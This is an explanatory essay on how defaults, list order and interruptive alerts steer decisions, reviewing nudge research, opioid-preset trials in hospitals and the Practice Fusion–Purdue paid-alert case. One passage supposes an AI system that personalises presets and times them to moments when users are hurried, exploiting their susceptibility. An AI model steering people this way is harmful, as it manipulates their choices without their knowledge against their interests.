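# How AI Systems Steer Decisions Through Defaults, Rankings and Alerts

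## How a default, an order or an alert changes a choice

Choice architecture is how options are presented to a person, including which ones appear, in what order, when, and what is already selected. Every paper form, menu, shop shelf and screen has a choice architecture. Psychologists and economists have measured how much it affects people's decisions for more than thirty years, mostly by testing fixed designs, such as a form or web page that was the same for everybody. AI systems now fill in values, order lists and decide when to show warnings in medical records, shops and assistants. The older research is the best starting point for judging how this affects people's choices.

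A doctor ordering a painkiller for a patient going home after a minor operation might see one of three screens. On the first, the quantity field is already filled in with 12 tablets, which the doctor can change. On the second, the field is blank, but the list of painkillers, which used to be alphabetical, has ibuprofen at the top and the opioids further down. On the third, the field is blank and the list is alphabetical, but when the doctor clicks to sign, a warning that the patient already takes a sedative covers the screen until the doctor dismisses it. The doctor can order the same drugs in the same amounts on all three screens.

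The 12 is a default, the value that takes effect if the person changes nothing. Researchers have run trials of such presets for opioids. The alternative is an active choice, where there is no default and the doctor must enter a number before the order will go through. Moving ibuprofen up the list relies on a position effect, a change in how often people choose an option due only to its place in the list. People tend to pay less attention to options further down. The box is an interruptive alert, a message that stops the work until the user responds. The same warning in a side panel would let the work continue. Clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts respond less well to the rest, which is called alert fatigue.

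All of these are kinds of "nudge", a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in their 2008 book of that name. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) gives their definition of a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or changing economic incentives much. The term also covers reminder letters and text messages, so averages over "nudges in general" are hard to interpret.

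The effect of an option's position is easy to mistake for the effect of something else. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, describe an experiment in which 750 people chose from an imaginary restaurant menu. Fewer picked a vegetarian dish when the menu listed those dishes in a separate section, and the experimenters thought other diners took the separate section as a sign to skip it. But that section also came last, while the ordinary menu listed a vegetarian dish first, so position could also explain the difference. Only a later experiment, which varied the order, could show that the separate section had an effect of its own.

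### Advice and layout

A default can change a choice without making a claim. If the quantity field in an order is already set to 12, that can increase the number of orders for twelve tablets, yet a doctor who disagrees has no claim to dispute and can only change the number. When a colleague says that twelve tablets are enough after a particular operation, the doctor can ask for the reasons and hold the colleague to account if the claim turns out to be wrong. Dung places nudging between informing and persuading on one side and coercing on the other. His example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, which gives customers no information about health and doesn't force anyone to eat anything.

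An alert combines advice and layout. Its text about the sedative is advice, which the doctor can question like any other advice. Interrupting the doctor at the moment of signing is part of the layout, and a designer can change that without changing the text.

Telling people that a preset is there to influence them does not seem to make them weigh it as they would an argument. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge does not depend on whether anyone has disclosed it, though it does depend on whether they already wanted the option it promotes.

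The word "recommended" beside the 12 is a harder case for the distinction because it mixes the two kinds of influence. It looks like advice, but it leaves out who recommends the 12, to whom and on what grounds, which a doctor would need to know in order to question it. It might mean "recommended by this hospital's surgeons for adults after this operation", or it might mean that a manufacturer paid for the badge. The badge also draws the eye, as a coloured border would. An experiment could separate the two influences by showing some doctors the word, others a plain coloured mark and others nothing. Any effect of the plain mark would come from layout, and any additional effect of the word would come from the claim.

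The evidence on a similar label is weak. Simmons and colleagues describe a study in Denmark, France, Italy and the United Kingdom in which a vegetarian meal was labeled "dish of the day" for some groups of students. Among the 362 students, 15.5 percent of those who saw the label chose the meal, compared with 12.7 percent of those who didn't. In Denmark, students chose the meal less often when it had the label. The researchers assigned a few time slots, rather than individual students, to the two conditions, so the small overall difference may only reflect differences between students who eat at different times.

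### Three explanations of the default effect

Most of the theory on why a number in a field changes what a trained person orders concerns defaults. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) use three channels that earlier researchers had proposed: effort, implied endorsement and a shifted reference point. These can operate together, but they lead to different predictions.

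If effort is the reason, the doctor keeps the 12 because replacing it takes a click, some typing and some thought. The default's effect should then grow as switching takes more work, and shrink when keeping and changing take the same effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. If effort explains the effect, that change alone should mean fewer people opt out. The effect should also be stronger when people are in a hurry. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) gave online participants a small sum and asked whether they would donate it, with either "donate" or "don't donate" as the default. In some of the experiments, people had only two seconds to decide. The "donate" default had a larger advantage when decision times were short, and little or none when they were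 longer. This result fits the effort explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the stakes were tiny (ten cents in the first experiment) and people in a hurry may rely on any cue.

On the endorsement account, the doctor assumes that whoever put 12 in the field had a reason. *Default pull*, an experimental paper on how defaults shape preferences, describes this as using a default for guidance in unfamiliar decisions. A newly qualified doctor should therefore follow the preset more than an experienced one, and anyone who distrusts its source should follow it less. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted whoever had set them. White and colleagues list a study of consumer products in which the effect reversed among sceptical buyers. Effort cannot explain a reversal, since saving effort always favours the default. Layout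 is also closer to advice than it first appears, because the doctor infers a recommendation that nobody has made. The 12 may come from a surgical guideline or from the number of tablets in a packet.

The reference-point account starts from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Once the 12 is in place, the doctor judges other amounts against it. Twenty tablets would have looked ordinary in a blank field but now look like eight extra. If people regard the preset as the status quo, this account predicts a default effect even when switching takes no effort and nobody trusts the source. In one experiment, labelling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive, even though the label had no real basis.

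Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out how much the effect of a default depends on implied endorsement, on the preset looking like the status quo, and on the effort of switching. Two trained raters judged how strongly the design of each default study was likely to trigger each of the three. Studies with more implied endorsement had larger effects, and so did studies in which the preset looked like the status quo, though the status-quo result weakened to borderline significance under a stricter statistical method. Effort made no detectable difference, but this result deserves little weight because the studies hardly varied in how hard it was to switch, and the raters were inferring what participants thought from a description of the form.

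### How large the effect is

The same paper is the main attempt to measure the effect of defaults. It pools 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, each comparing an opt-out version of a choice (the option applies unless you refuse it) with an opt-in version (it applies only if you ask for it). The average difference was d = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or 0.68 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people vary. If the outcome follows a bell curve, the average person in the opt-out group is above about three quarters of the opt-in group.

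For yes-or-no choices, opt-out defaults raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average. If 40 people in 100 take an option when they have to ask for it, about 67 would take it when they get it unless they refuse. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the team's own popular account in Behavioral Scientist, describes this as "27 percent more often", which would mean a rise from 40 people to only about 51.

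Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were clearly negative. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. Defaults can also backfire in medicine. White and colleagues cite a study in which 75 percent of parents accepted a human papillomavirus vaccine for their sons under opt-in, but only 52 percent did under opt-out. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that mailing people a ready-made colonoscopy appointment also lowered attendance compared with letting them book for themselves.

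The 0.68 measures the difference between two opposite defaults, not how far either one moves people from what they would pick with no default. A well-known organ donation experiment from 2003 tested all three conditions. The share who agreed to donate was 82 percent with donation as the default, 79 percent with an active choice, and 42 percent with non-donation as the default. Nearly the whole gap between the defaults came from the opt-in form lowering agreement. Someone who saw only the 82 and 42 percent figures might overestimate how much the opt-out form raised it.

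### The dispute over publication bias

These studies come largely from journals. Trials that find no effect are harder to publish, and researchers may never write them up, so an average over the literature comes out too high. The dispute over how much too high began with a larger collection of studies. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of every kind and reported an average d of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults alone was 0.62. The team saw signs of publication bias in its data, where small studies tended to show the big effects. It calculated that adjusting for moderate bias would cut the average to 0.31, and for severe bias to 0.08 in the corrected figures.

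Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over many models of the bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. The data fit an average of zero and an average above zero about equally well, so the title's "no evidence" does not mean evidence of no effect. They did find evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information or reminders. For the group that contains defaults, which they call "structure", the estimate dropped from 0.58 to 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, with odds of about three to one in favour of a real effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages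 between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism.

Statistical corrections rely on guesses about the missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this by obtaining every trial, published or not, run by two large American "nudge units", which are teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The average nudge raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in 26 trials from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the 126 government trials, which covered 23 million people. In the final version of the study, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. The research blog Data Colada showed that dropping one doubtful experiment on the sale of organic bananas lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

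The government figure of 1.4 points is a good estimate of the effect of a better letter from a city government, but a poor one for a prefilled number on an ordering screen. Most of the nudges in the analysis were reworded letters, emails and reminders. The units could rarely change a default, and the analysis left out the one trial that did.

The dispute continues. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91 percent of the published estimates are positive. The model attributes the missing failures to non-publication, but the data are also consistent with most nudges doing a little good and a few doing a lot. That objection seems right, and the government trials, which had no missing results, do show a small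 positive average. The article also computes the average among positive effects only, and gets 0.26 from the model Maier and colleagues used. This figure is less helpful than it looks, because any spread of effects centred on zero has a positive half, and a designer presetting a number does not know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

Several meta-analyses report similar average effects for defaults, including 0.58 in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, but these averages are not corrected for publication bias and may all share it. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for missing studies and concluded that, if anything, larger effects were absent from the record, though they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Better evidence comes from an experiment, described in a 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues, that tried one default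 on eleven separate pools of participants. It worked in ten, with effects from about 0.2 to 0.9. The effect of defaults is therefore very probably real and usually larger than that of other nudges, but its size in a new setting is close to unpredictable. The effects of nudges on clinicians also vary widely. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 review of nudges meant to get clinicians to talk with patients about their aims for treatment, found that the nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about four on average, but the plausible range for the next hospital to try one ran from a cut in the odds of more than half to a 46-fold rise.

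### Whether a layout can be neutral

Thaler and Sunstein have long argued that nobody can avoid choice architecture. Some painkiller has to come first in the list. The quantity field either holds a number or is blank, and a blank field takes the doctor time to fill in on every order. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn policymakers that inadvertent and seemingly trivial details of a design can substantially change the size of a default effect. On this view, influence alone is no reason to object to a design, because every screen influences the doctor, and the designer may as well choose the arrangement that does the most good.

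It is hard to deny that every page must present its options somehow, but this justifies less than people sometimes claim, because layouts serve different purposes. An alphabetical list favours drugs whose names begin with A, but it isn't designed to benefit anyone, whereas a list ordered by manufacturers' payments benefits the companies that pay most. A preset quantity of 12 may be based on what patients need after the operation, and one of 30 on what a seller would like them to buy. Designers and regulators call an interface a dark pattern when it leads users into choices they would not otherwise make, against their own interests, and the need for some layout does not excuse it.

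Defaults also differ in strength. Asking people to make an active choice is not neutral, but it gives a baseline. In the organ donation experiment, the opt-out form moved people 3 points from that baseline and the opt-in form moved them 37, so it would be odd to call the two equally intrusive just because both are defaults. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists other features that matter ethically, including how invasive a default is and how visible the decision is to the person making it. A weak nudge can still be objectionable. Dung argues that when a nudge works less well than hoped, its benefits shrink while some objections stay as they were. For example, the objection that people cannot see how someone is steering them still applies when the effect is small.

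Nearly all of this evidence concerns layouts fixed in advance. If a hospital committee sets a default quantity of 12, every doctor sees the same number, and anyone who doubts it can find the screen and ask the committee about it. A model that sets the layout can preset 12 for one doctor and 20 for another, reorder the list between patients, and time the alert for a particular moment. In a generated interface, where a model composes the screen at the time of use, there may be no standard version to inspect. People also respond differently to defaults, which makes the average effect a poor forecast, and a system can exploit those differences if it records who accepts which preset and adjusts to that. It could use them helpfully, to fit the quantity to the patient, or it could learn to present a default when the doctor has only two seconds to spare, which is when defaults had the strongest effect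 in experiments by White and colleagues.

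## Preset tablet counts in opioid prescriptions

An electronic prescription has a field for the number of tablets. Hospitals can store a default number for each product, which the software fills in when a clinician picks that product. At Montefiore Medical Center in New York, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) counted 44 opioid products, most of which were preset to 30 tablets or left blank (*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*). At Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) set up the form so that typing the drug's name filled in 12 tablets at four a day, a three-day supply (*Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*). Clinicians can type over the preset number without giving a reason.

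Hospitals began lowering these presets because patients often take home more opioid tablets than they use, and other people can misuse the leftovers. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that the risk of opioid use disorder rises with the number of tablets in the first prescription. It reports that 42 percent of American emergency departments have presets above 12 tablets.

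### Rotating the number in two emergency departments

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues (2020) ran the trial that varied the preset most directly, in the emergency departments of UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco and Highland Hospital in Oakland. The presets there had been 20 and 12 tablets, respectively, according to Fernandez (2020), in *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings*. Over five four-week blocks, the researchers randomly switched the preset among 5, 10, 15 and blank. Nobody told the clinicians about the changes or the study, according to the trial's registration, UCSF's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*.

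The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that clinicians prescribed an average of 0.19 more tablets for each tablet added to the preset (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22). At that rate, cutting the preset from 20 to 5 would reduce the average prescription by about 2.9 tablets (15 × 0.19 = 2.85). A direct comparison of prescriptions under those two presets also found a difference of 2.9 tablets (2.1 to 3.8). This is about a fifth of the average prescription before the trial, which was 14.8 tablets. It also means that clinicians undid about four fifths of the 15-tablet cut to the preset.

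The slope could arise because every clinician shifts slightly towards the preset, or because clinicians accept the preset in about a fifth of prescriptions and ignore it in the rest. In the second case, cutting the preset from 20 to 5 would take 15 tablets from some patients and none from most. Other evidence suggests that outright acceptance is common. In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018) studied an emergency department that removed a preset of 20 without telling its staff. Before the change, half of opioid prescriptions were for exactly 20 tablets, and the share fell to 23 percent once the field was blank.

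The effect was also uneven across presets, which a single slope doesn't show. Prescriptions were 1.8 tablets smaller under the preset of 5 than under either 10 or 15, so going from 10 to 15 seems to have made no difference. Prescriptions were also larger under a preset of 10 than under one of 12. This may be due to differences between the hospitals, because the trial never randomised the presets of 12 and 20. NEJM Journal Watch explains that these were each department's usual setting, and that the team measured prescribing under them before and after the rotation. Any comparison with 12 or 20 therefore partly compares Highland with UCSF, or one season with another. When the team adjusted for other factors, the slope fell to 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12), which would mean that cutting the preset from 20 to 5 reduced prescriptions by only 1.2 tablets. The preset clearly had an effect, but 2.9 tablets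 is probably towards the high end of the possible range.

### Why before-and-after studies find more

Bachhuber and colleagues randomised Montefiore's 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments. Half received a uniform preset of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions, and half kept the existing mixture of 30-tablet presets and blank fields. The trial covered 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after it. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the sites with the new preset than at the others (6.1 to 9.2).

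At the sites with the new preset, that share rose from 38.3 to 54.1 percent, or almost 16 points. It also rose at the sites that kept the old form, from 28.4 to 36.0 percent. American doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids, influenced by a 2016 guideline from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), new state rules and heavy publicity. If Montefiore had changed every site at once and compared the two periods, it would have attributed the whole rise to the preset. A randomised trial can subtract this background trend, because the trend affects both groups.

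The trial's other main result, a reduction of 2.1 tablets per prescription, is less certain. The unadjusted average fell from 32.2 to 25.3 tablets at the sites with the new preset and from 45.1 to 34.7 at the others, so the drop was larger at the sites without it. The new preset shows an advantage only after the statistical model adjusts for differences between sites, prescribers and patients. The averages are also far above the medians, which were 15 tablets or fewer, so some very large prescriptions must be pulling them up. The share of small prescriptions is better evidence because a few very large ones can't distort it.

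Ancker and colleagues had no control group, but they tried to account for the existing trend. When Weill Cornell introduced a preset of 12 tablets, its share of prescriptions for three days or less rose from about 12 to 31 percent. They fitted a line to the earlier fortnightly figures, extended it past the date of the change and measured a jump of 11 points above it. They made the same change at the Institute for Family Health, a network of clinics for poorer patients, where 44 percent of prescriptions already met the guideline. The jump there was 7 points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 17. They suggest that the clinics had little room to improve. That may be right, but the interval includes Weill Cornell's 11 points, so the data don't show that the two organisations responded differently.

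*The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024) makes the largest claim. It covers 191,379 operations in a Connecticut hospital system that cut its preset from 30 tablets to 12 in May 2017. The average opioid prescription shrank by 35 percent between 2017 and 2021, which the researchers interpret as a growing benefit of the lower preset. But their records start in the month of the change, so there is no earlier trend to compare with, and the number of opioid prescriptions statewide fell by 20 percent over the same years. It is hard to tell from these data how much of the 35 percent reduction the preset caused.

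Selective publication may also inflate the before-and-after results, most of which come from a single hospital or system. Randomised trials, however, can understate an effect. About 5 percent of Montefiore's prescribers worked at both intervention and control sites and could have carried habits between them. In a rotation like Montoy's, four weeks is a short time for a habit formed under the old preset to fade. At Montefiore, the rise in small prescriptions was 2 percentage points larger after the first six months than during them.

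### A blank field or a low number

A hospital that thinks its preset is too high can lower it or remove it. Removing it makes prescribers choose a number themselves. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study of removal, though its data are from 2017 and 2018. An emergency department in Memphis had a preset of 20 tablets for its most common opioid, originally meant to speed up prescribing. In the four months after the department removed it, the average prescription fell 15 percent, from 18.2 to 15.4 tablets. The study had no control group, and Tennessee was changing its opioid laws around that time, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

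The drop varied widely by type of clinician. In emergency medicine, senior doctors, trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all cut their prescriptions by about five or six tablets, as did senior surgeons. Surgical trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants hardly changed theirs. Lord and colleagues suspect that the old preset had become a habit for these groups, since senior surgeons treating similar patients did cut back. But the study had no data on diagnoses or injury severity, and trainees may well have seen different cases.

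Emergency trainees and their seniors responded about equally to the preset, which doesn't fit the idea that juniors rely on presets more. Johnson and colleagues found a difference by profession when a San Francisco emergency department lowered its preset from 20 to 12 tablets in 2021. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants cut their prescriptions by 2.3 and 2.8 tablets, and physicians by 1.2. But physicians had already been prescribing less, so they had less to cut.

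After a blank field replaced the preset in the study by Santistevan and colleagues, the median fell from 20 tablets to 15 and quantities became more varied. They think the variation may be good, because a sprain and a fracture call for different amounts. But they acknowledge that each doctor may have replaced the hospital's number with a personal one and used it for every patient, in which case the combined data would look the same. A low preset, by contrast, makes quantities more uniform. When two emergency departments went from a blank field to a preset of 10, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 percent, as Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018) found in *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*.

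*Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) is the best randomised comparison of a preset with an active choice. The researchers wanted hospital doctors to order more anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen, and hoped that patients would then need fewer opioids. They had already tried requiring doctors to decide about these drugs at every admission, but 22 percent of patients got an order both with and without the requirement. In the new trial, they randomised 1,049 clinicians either to that active choice or to a form with the order already ticked. Clinicians ordered the drugs in 36 percent of admissions with the active choice and 43 percent with the ticked box.

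An active choice therefore makes sense when the right number of tablets varies widely between patients and the hospital mainly wants to remove a bad preset. A low preset moves prescriptions toward a particular number more strongly, so the hospital needs better reasons for choosing that number.

### Saved keystrokes

A blank field also makes clinicians do more work. Two informatics specialists on Ancker's team counted every click and entry in the prescription form. With the new preset, a prescription for 12 tablets took 9 keystrokes, and any other quantity took 24. At the Institute for Family Health, where every field had been blank, all prescriptions had taken 24. Clinicians there wrote 148 prescriptions within the guideline in the six months before the change and 147 in the six months after, but the keystrokes for them fell from 3,552 to 1,323. These totals are estimates, calculated by multiplying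 the number of prescriptions by 24 or 9, and nobody timed the clinicians. Still, the preset saves work for anyone who wanted 12 tablets anyway, which an alert urging smaller prescriptions can't do.

It is less clear whether the preset changes prescribing because it saves typing. The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues could not settle this, because effort hardly varied between its studies. It hardly varied here either, since after the change, entering 12 tablets took 15 fewer keystrokes than entering any other number at both organisations. Both had also sent a system-wide email explaining that the new preset followed the CDC guideline, so clinicians had a reason to see it as a recommendation as well as a shortcut. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the typing while keeping the preset number the same, for example by offering one-click buttons for several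 quantities and preselecting one of them.

Changing the preset count seems to affect prescribing even when the change is announced. Montoy's team changed the numbers without announcing it, while Johnson and colleagues announced their cut from 20 to 12 by email and at staff meetings, and the average prescription still fell from 14.0 to 12.0 tablets. Their study had no control group, so it can't show whether the announcement strengthened or weakened the effect.

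### What a wrong preset does

The clinicians in these trials had years of training, wrote such prescriptions routinely and worked at a time when the dangers of opioids were constantly in the news. Maria Raven, the senior researcher on Montoy's trial, told Fernandez she found it striking that a preset still affected them. The effect was modest, and clinicians changed the preset number in many cases.

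Researchers usually present the effect of changing presets as good news, because the new presets were lower and closer to the guidelines. The old presets also influenced prescriptions. The preset of 20 in Memphis was there to save time, and prescriptions got smaller after it was removed, which suggests that for years some patients had gone home with extra tablets because of it. An order drafted by an AI system would have a preset like this in every field.

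The trial by Bongiovanni and colleagues shows more directly how a preset spreads errors along with good decisions. Anti-inflammatory drugs can be dangerous for people with kidney disease or recent bleeding in the gut, and both versions of the form listed these risks just below the order. Doctors ordered the drugs despite a recorded contraindication in 6.4 percent of admissions with the ticked box, compared with 4.9 percent with the active choice. Among patients with a contraindication, the rate rose from 18 percent with the active choice to 25 percent with the ticked box. The team found no clear increase in deaths, kidney injuries or bleeding. After the trial, the hospital changed the form so that the box starts unticked whenever the record shows a contraindication.

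That fix works because the software already held the relevant facts about the patient, which a single preset for everyone ignores. But an adaptive preset is limited by the patient's record, and Bongiovanni and colleagues note that some contraindications were not in a form they could extract.

### From fewer tablets to better health

Almost all of these studies measured what clinicians ordered. Montoy's team considered the risk of harm to patients "very low" and overprescribing far more dangerous than underprescribing. Bachhuber and colleagues checked for harm by following patients for 30 days, and found no significant difference in primary care visits, emergency visits or hospital admissions, or in the share of patients who got another opioid prescription. Patients at the sites with the preset of 10 received 2.7 fewer tablets over the month, but the difference in total opioid dose was no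 longer statistically significant, so later prescriptions may have made up for part of the cut. The team had data only on care within Montefiore, and none on pain or on whether patients took the tablets.

An exploratory analysis was more worrying. The preset raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more, among patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, than among those prescribed weaker ones. The researchers had not expected the extra visits and suggest that some patients came back with untreated pain. They ran many such comparisons, so this may be a chance result, but it's also what one would expect if 10 tablets is too few for people in severe pain.

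One way to reduce that risk is to ask patients how many doses they use. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, surveyed people aged 12 to 25 who had had their tonsils out at the University of Michigan. The median patient took 6.5 opioid doses, while the preset was 30. The team lowered the preset to 12 for one surgical service and used another as a comparison. The number of doses prescribed fell by 29 percent relative to the comparison group, and patients reported no change in pain control. Even a preset based on patients' reported use doesn't suit everyone, since a quarter of those surveyed had used more than 14 doses.

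Chua and colleagues report no change in refills, but their estimate was a rise of 22.6 percentage points, with an interval from just below zero to 45.5. With only 237 patients, the study could easily have missed a real increase. This work is meant to reduce opioid dependence and overdoses, but both are rarer and slower to appear than refills, and none of these trials was designed to detect a change in them.

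## A drug company's paid alert in the Practice Fusion record system

Around the time that the hospitals lowered their opioid presets so that doctors would prescribe fewer tablets, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made medical-record software, let an opioid manufacturer help design an alert intended to raise prescriptions. Practice Fusion admitted this in January 2020 in a *Statement of Facts* agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice (2020). Prosecutors called the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X" in the document, but it was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty to its own part ten months later.

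### Free software, paid alerts

Practice Fusion gave clinicians its electronic health record software for free, and tens of thousands of them used it during millions of patient visits a month. Drug companies paid Practice Fusion to create clinical decision support alerts, messages that suggested a test, an assessment or some documentation for the patient the clinician was seeing. Federal regulations provided for such alerts in record software, so doctors had reason to regard them as an ordinary medical feature.

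Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in autumn 2013. They considered a tool to check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea. In early 2014 a Purdue employee told the chief executive about the plan to get the company's pain tools into Practice Fusion's software. The reporter Derek Brouwer (2020) quotes the reply from the court filings: "The key is understanding how it grows or protects scripts", meaning prescriptions.

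By 2015 doctors had become warier of opioids, and the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling. Practice Fusion's sales staff offered Purdue an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids or were taking immediate-release ones. Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. These earned Purdue more than immediate-release opioids did and were more dangerous.

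A Practice Fusion employee modelled what the alert would earn for Purdue. The April 2015 version projected 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per patient. The company calculated that Purdue would get back 5.8 to 7.8 times its costs. The same employee told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal." The sales team would explain those figures in person.

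The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, made up of $144,600 for a "retrospective analysis" and $815,100 for work on the alert. Practice Fusion had included a study in its proposal partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project, although the Purdue product managers at the pitch meeting had shown no interest in one. In the contract, both companies agreed to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product.

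### From a pain score to a treatment menu

The alerts went live on 6 July 2016. There were three, and a single patient could set off all of them over time.

The scoring alert encouraged the clinician to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The questionnaire alert appeared if the patient had a chronic pain diagnosis, or had given two or more pain scores of at least four in the previous three months. It suggested a Brief Pain Inventory, a set of questions about how bad the pain was now, on average, at its worst and at its least, and how it affected the patient.

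The planning alert prompted the clinician to create a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had scored four or higher twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. The clinician filled in the plan from a drop-down menu with nine entries:

- adjuvant drugs, such as antispasmodics
- biofeedback
- interventional or nerve-stimulation treatment
- non-opioid painkillers
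- treatment without drugs, such as physical therapy
- opioid therapy, with "short-acting, long-acting/extended release" in brackets
- pain resolved
- referral to a pain specialist
- surgery

The menu did not mention OxyContin, and the alert contained no instruction to prescribe an opioid. The original entries were in alphabetical order, with opioids sixth, so the design didn't depend on where opioids appeared in the list.

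### Where the steering lay

Much of the influence came before the doctor saw the menu. Purdue had been considering pain assessments "at every visit and before every RX", according to a Practice Fusion email from March 2015. The pain scores recorded through the scoring alert triggered the other two alerts. Doctors had a stronger reason to treat pain after recording a score, going through a page of questions about it and being asked for a plan than if they had never raised the subject. Each step is medically defensible, and asking about pain can help patients whose doctors would otherwise overlook it.

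The trigger conditions also included patients for whom extended-release opioids made little sense. Someone who sprained an ankle in March and rated the pain five, then returned in May with an unrelated backache rated four, would meet the condition for a plan. The menu would then offer extended-release opioids for two short-lived problems. Yet the trigger was narrower than the federal quality measure cited in the contract, under which doctors should write a plan after every positive pain assessment. The alert appeared only for chronic or repeated pain. A long-acting drug looks most plausible for patients with that kind of pain, so the restriction would have suited Purdue. But a higher threshold also reduces interruptions, so it doesn't by itself show a commercial motive.

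The menu is the clearest evidence that the alert was designed to steer doctors. Purdue's staff had asked for it to list the treatments discussed in a 2016 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, plus opioids. The article also identified extended-release opioids as a risk factor for overdose and described precautions such as urine tests and screening for addiction, but the companies left all of this out. Two weeks after the contract took effect, the CDC published its guideline advising doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and to start with an immediate-release opioid if they prescribed one. Staff at both companies read the guideline before the launch but did not use its recommendations. According to NPR's *Health care software firm fined 145m in opioid scheme with drug companies* (2020), the U.S. attorney for Vermont, Christina Nolan, said Purdue had also rejected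 a plan to put addiction warnings in the alerts.

The menu presented extended-release opioids as equal alternatives to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. Because the patient's scores had triggered the alert, the doctor could reasonably assume that every option suited that patient. The menu therefore implied an endorsement of each option, even though none was preselected. Listing the options alphabetically did not prevent this, because Purdue had influenced which ones were included.

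In January 2016 a Purdue marketing manager proposed a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. The manager expected this to make doctors reassess the treatment later. A Practice Fusion salesman with no medical training in pain sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. The company's chief medical officer, who also lacked experience prescribing them, approved the draft. The final version mentioned the drugs only in a few words in brackets.

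### What the prescribing figures can show

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. By the time Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019, they had fired about 230 million times. The U.S. Department of Justice and the company agreed that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than clinicians who did not.

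That comparison can't show how much the alerts changed prescribing, because the two groups probably treated different patients. The questionnaire and planning alerts appeared only for people with chronic or repeated pain. A clinician who saw many such people would get more alerts and also write more prescriptions for strong painkillers, even if the alerts had no effect. Clinicians who never received an alert may also have been unusual. The alerts had reached 97,000 clinicians within five months, in a system with tens of thousands of active users, which means few busy users can have missed them.

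At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion also told Purdue that there had been a "general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert's launch, and showed charts of each type's share of prescriptions. But the extended-release share could rise even if prescriptions for both types fell, as long as immediate-release prescriptions fell faster. This was a real possibility, because American doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids.

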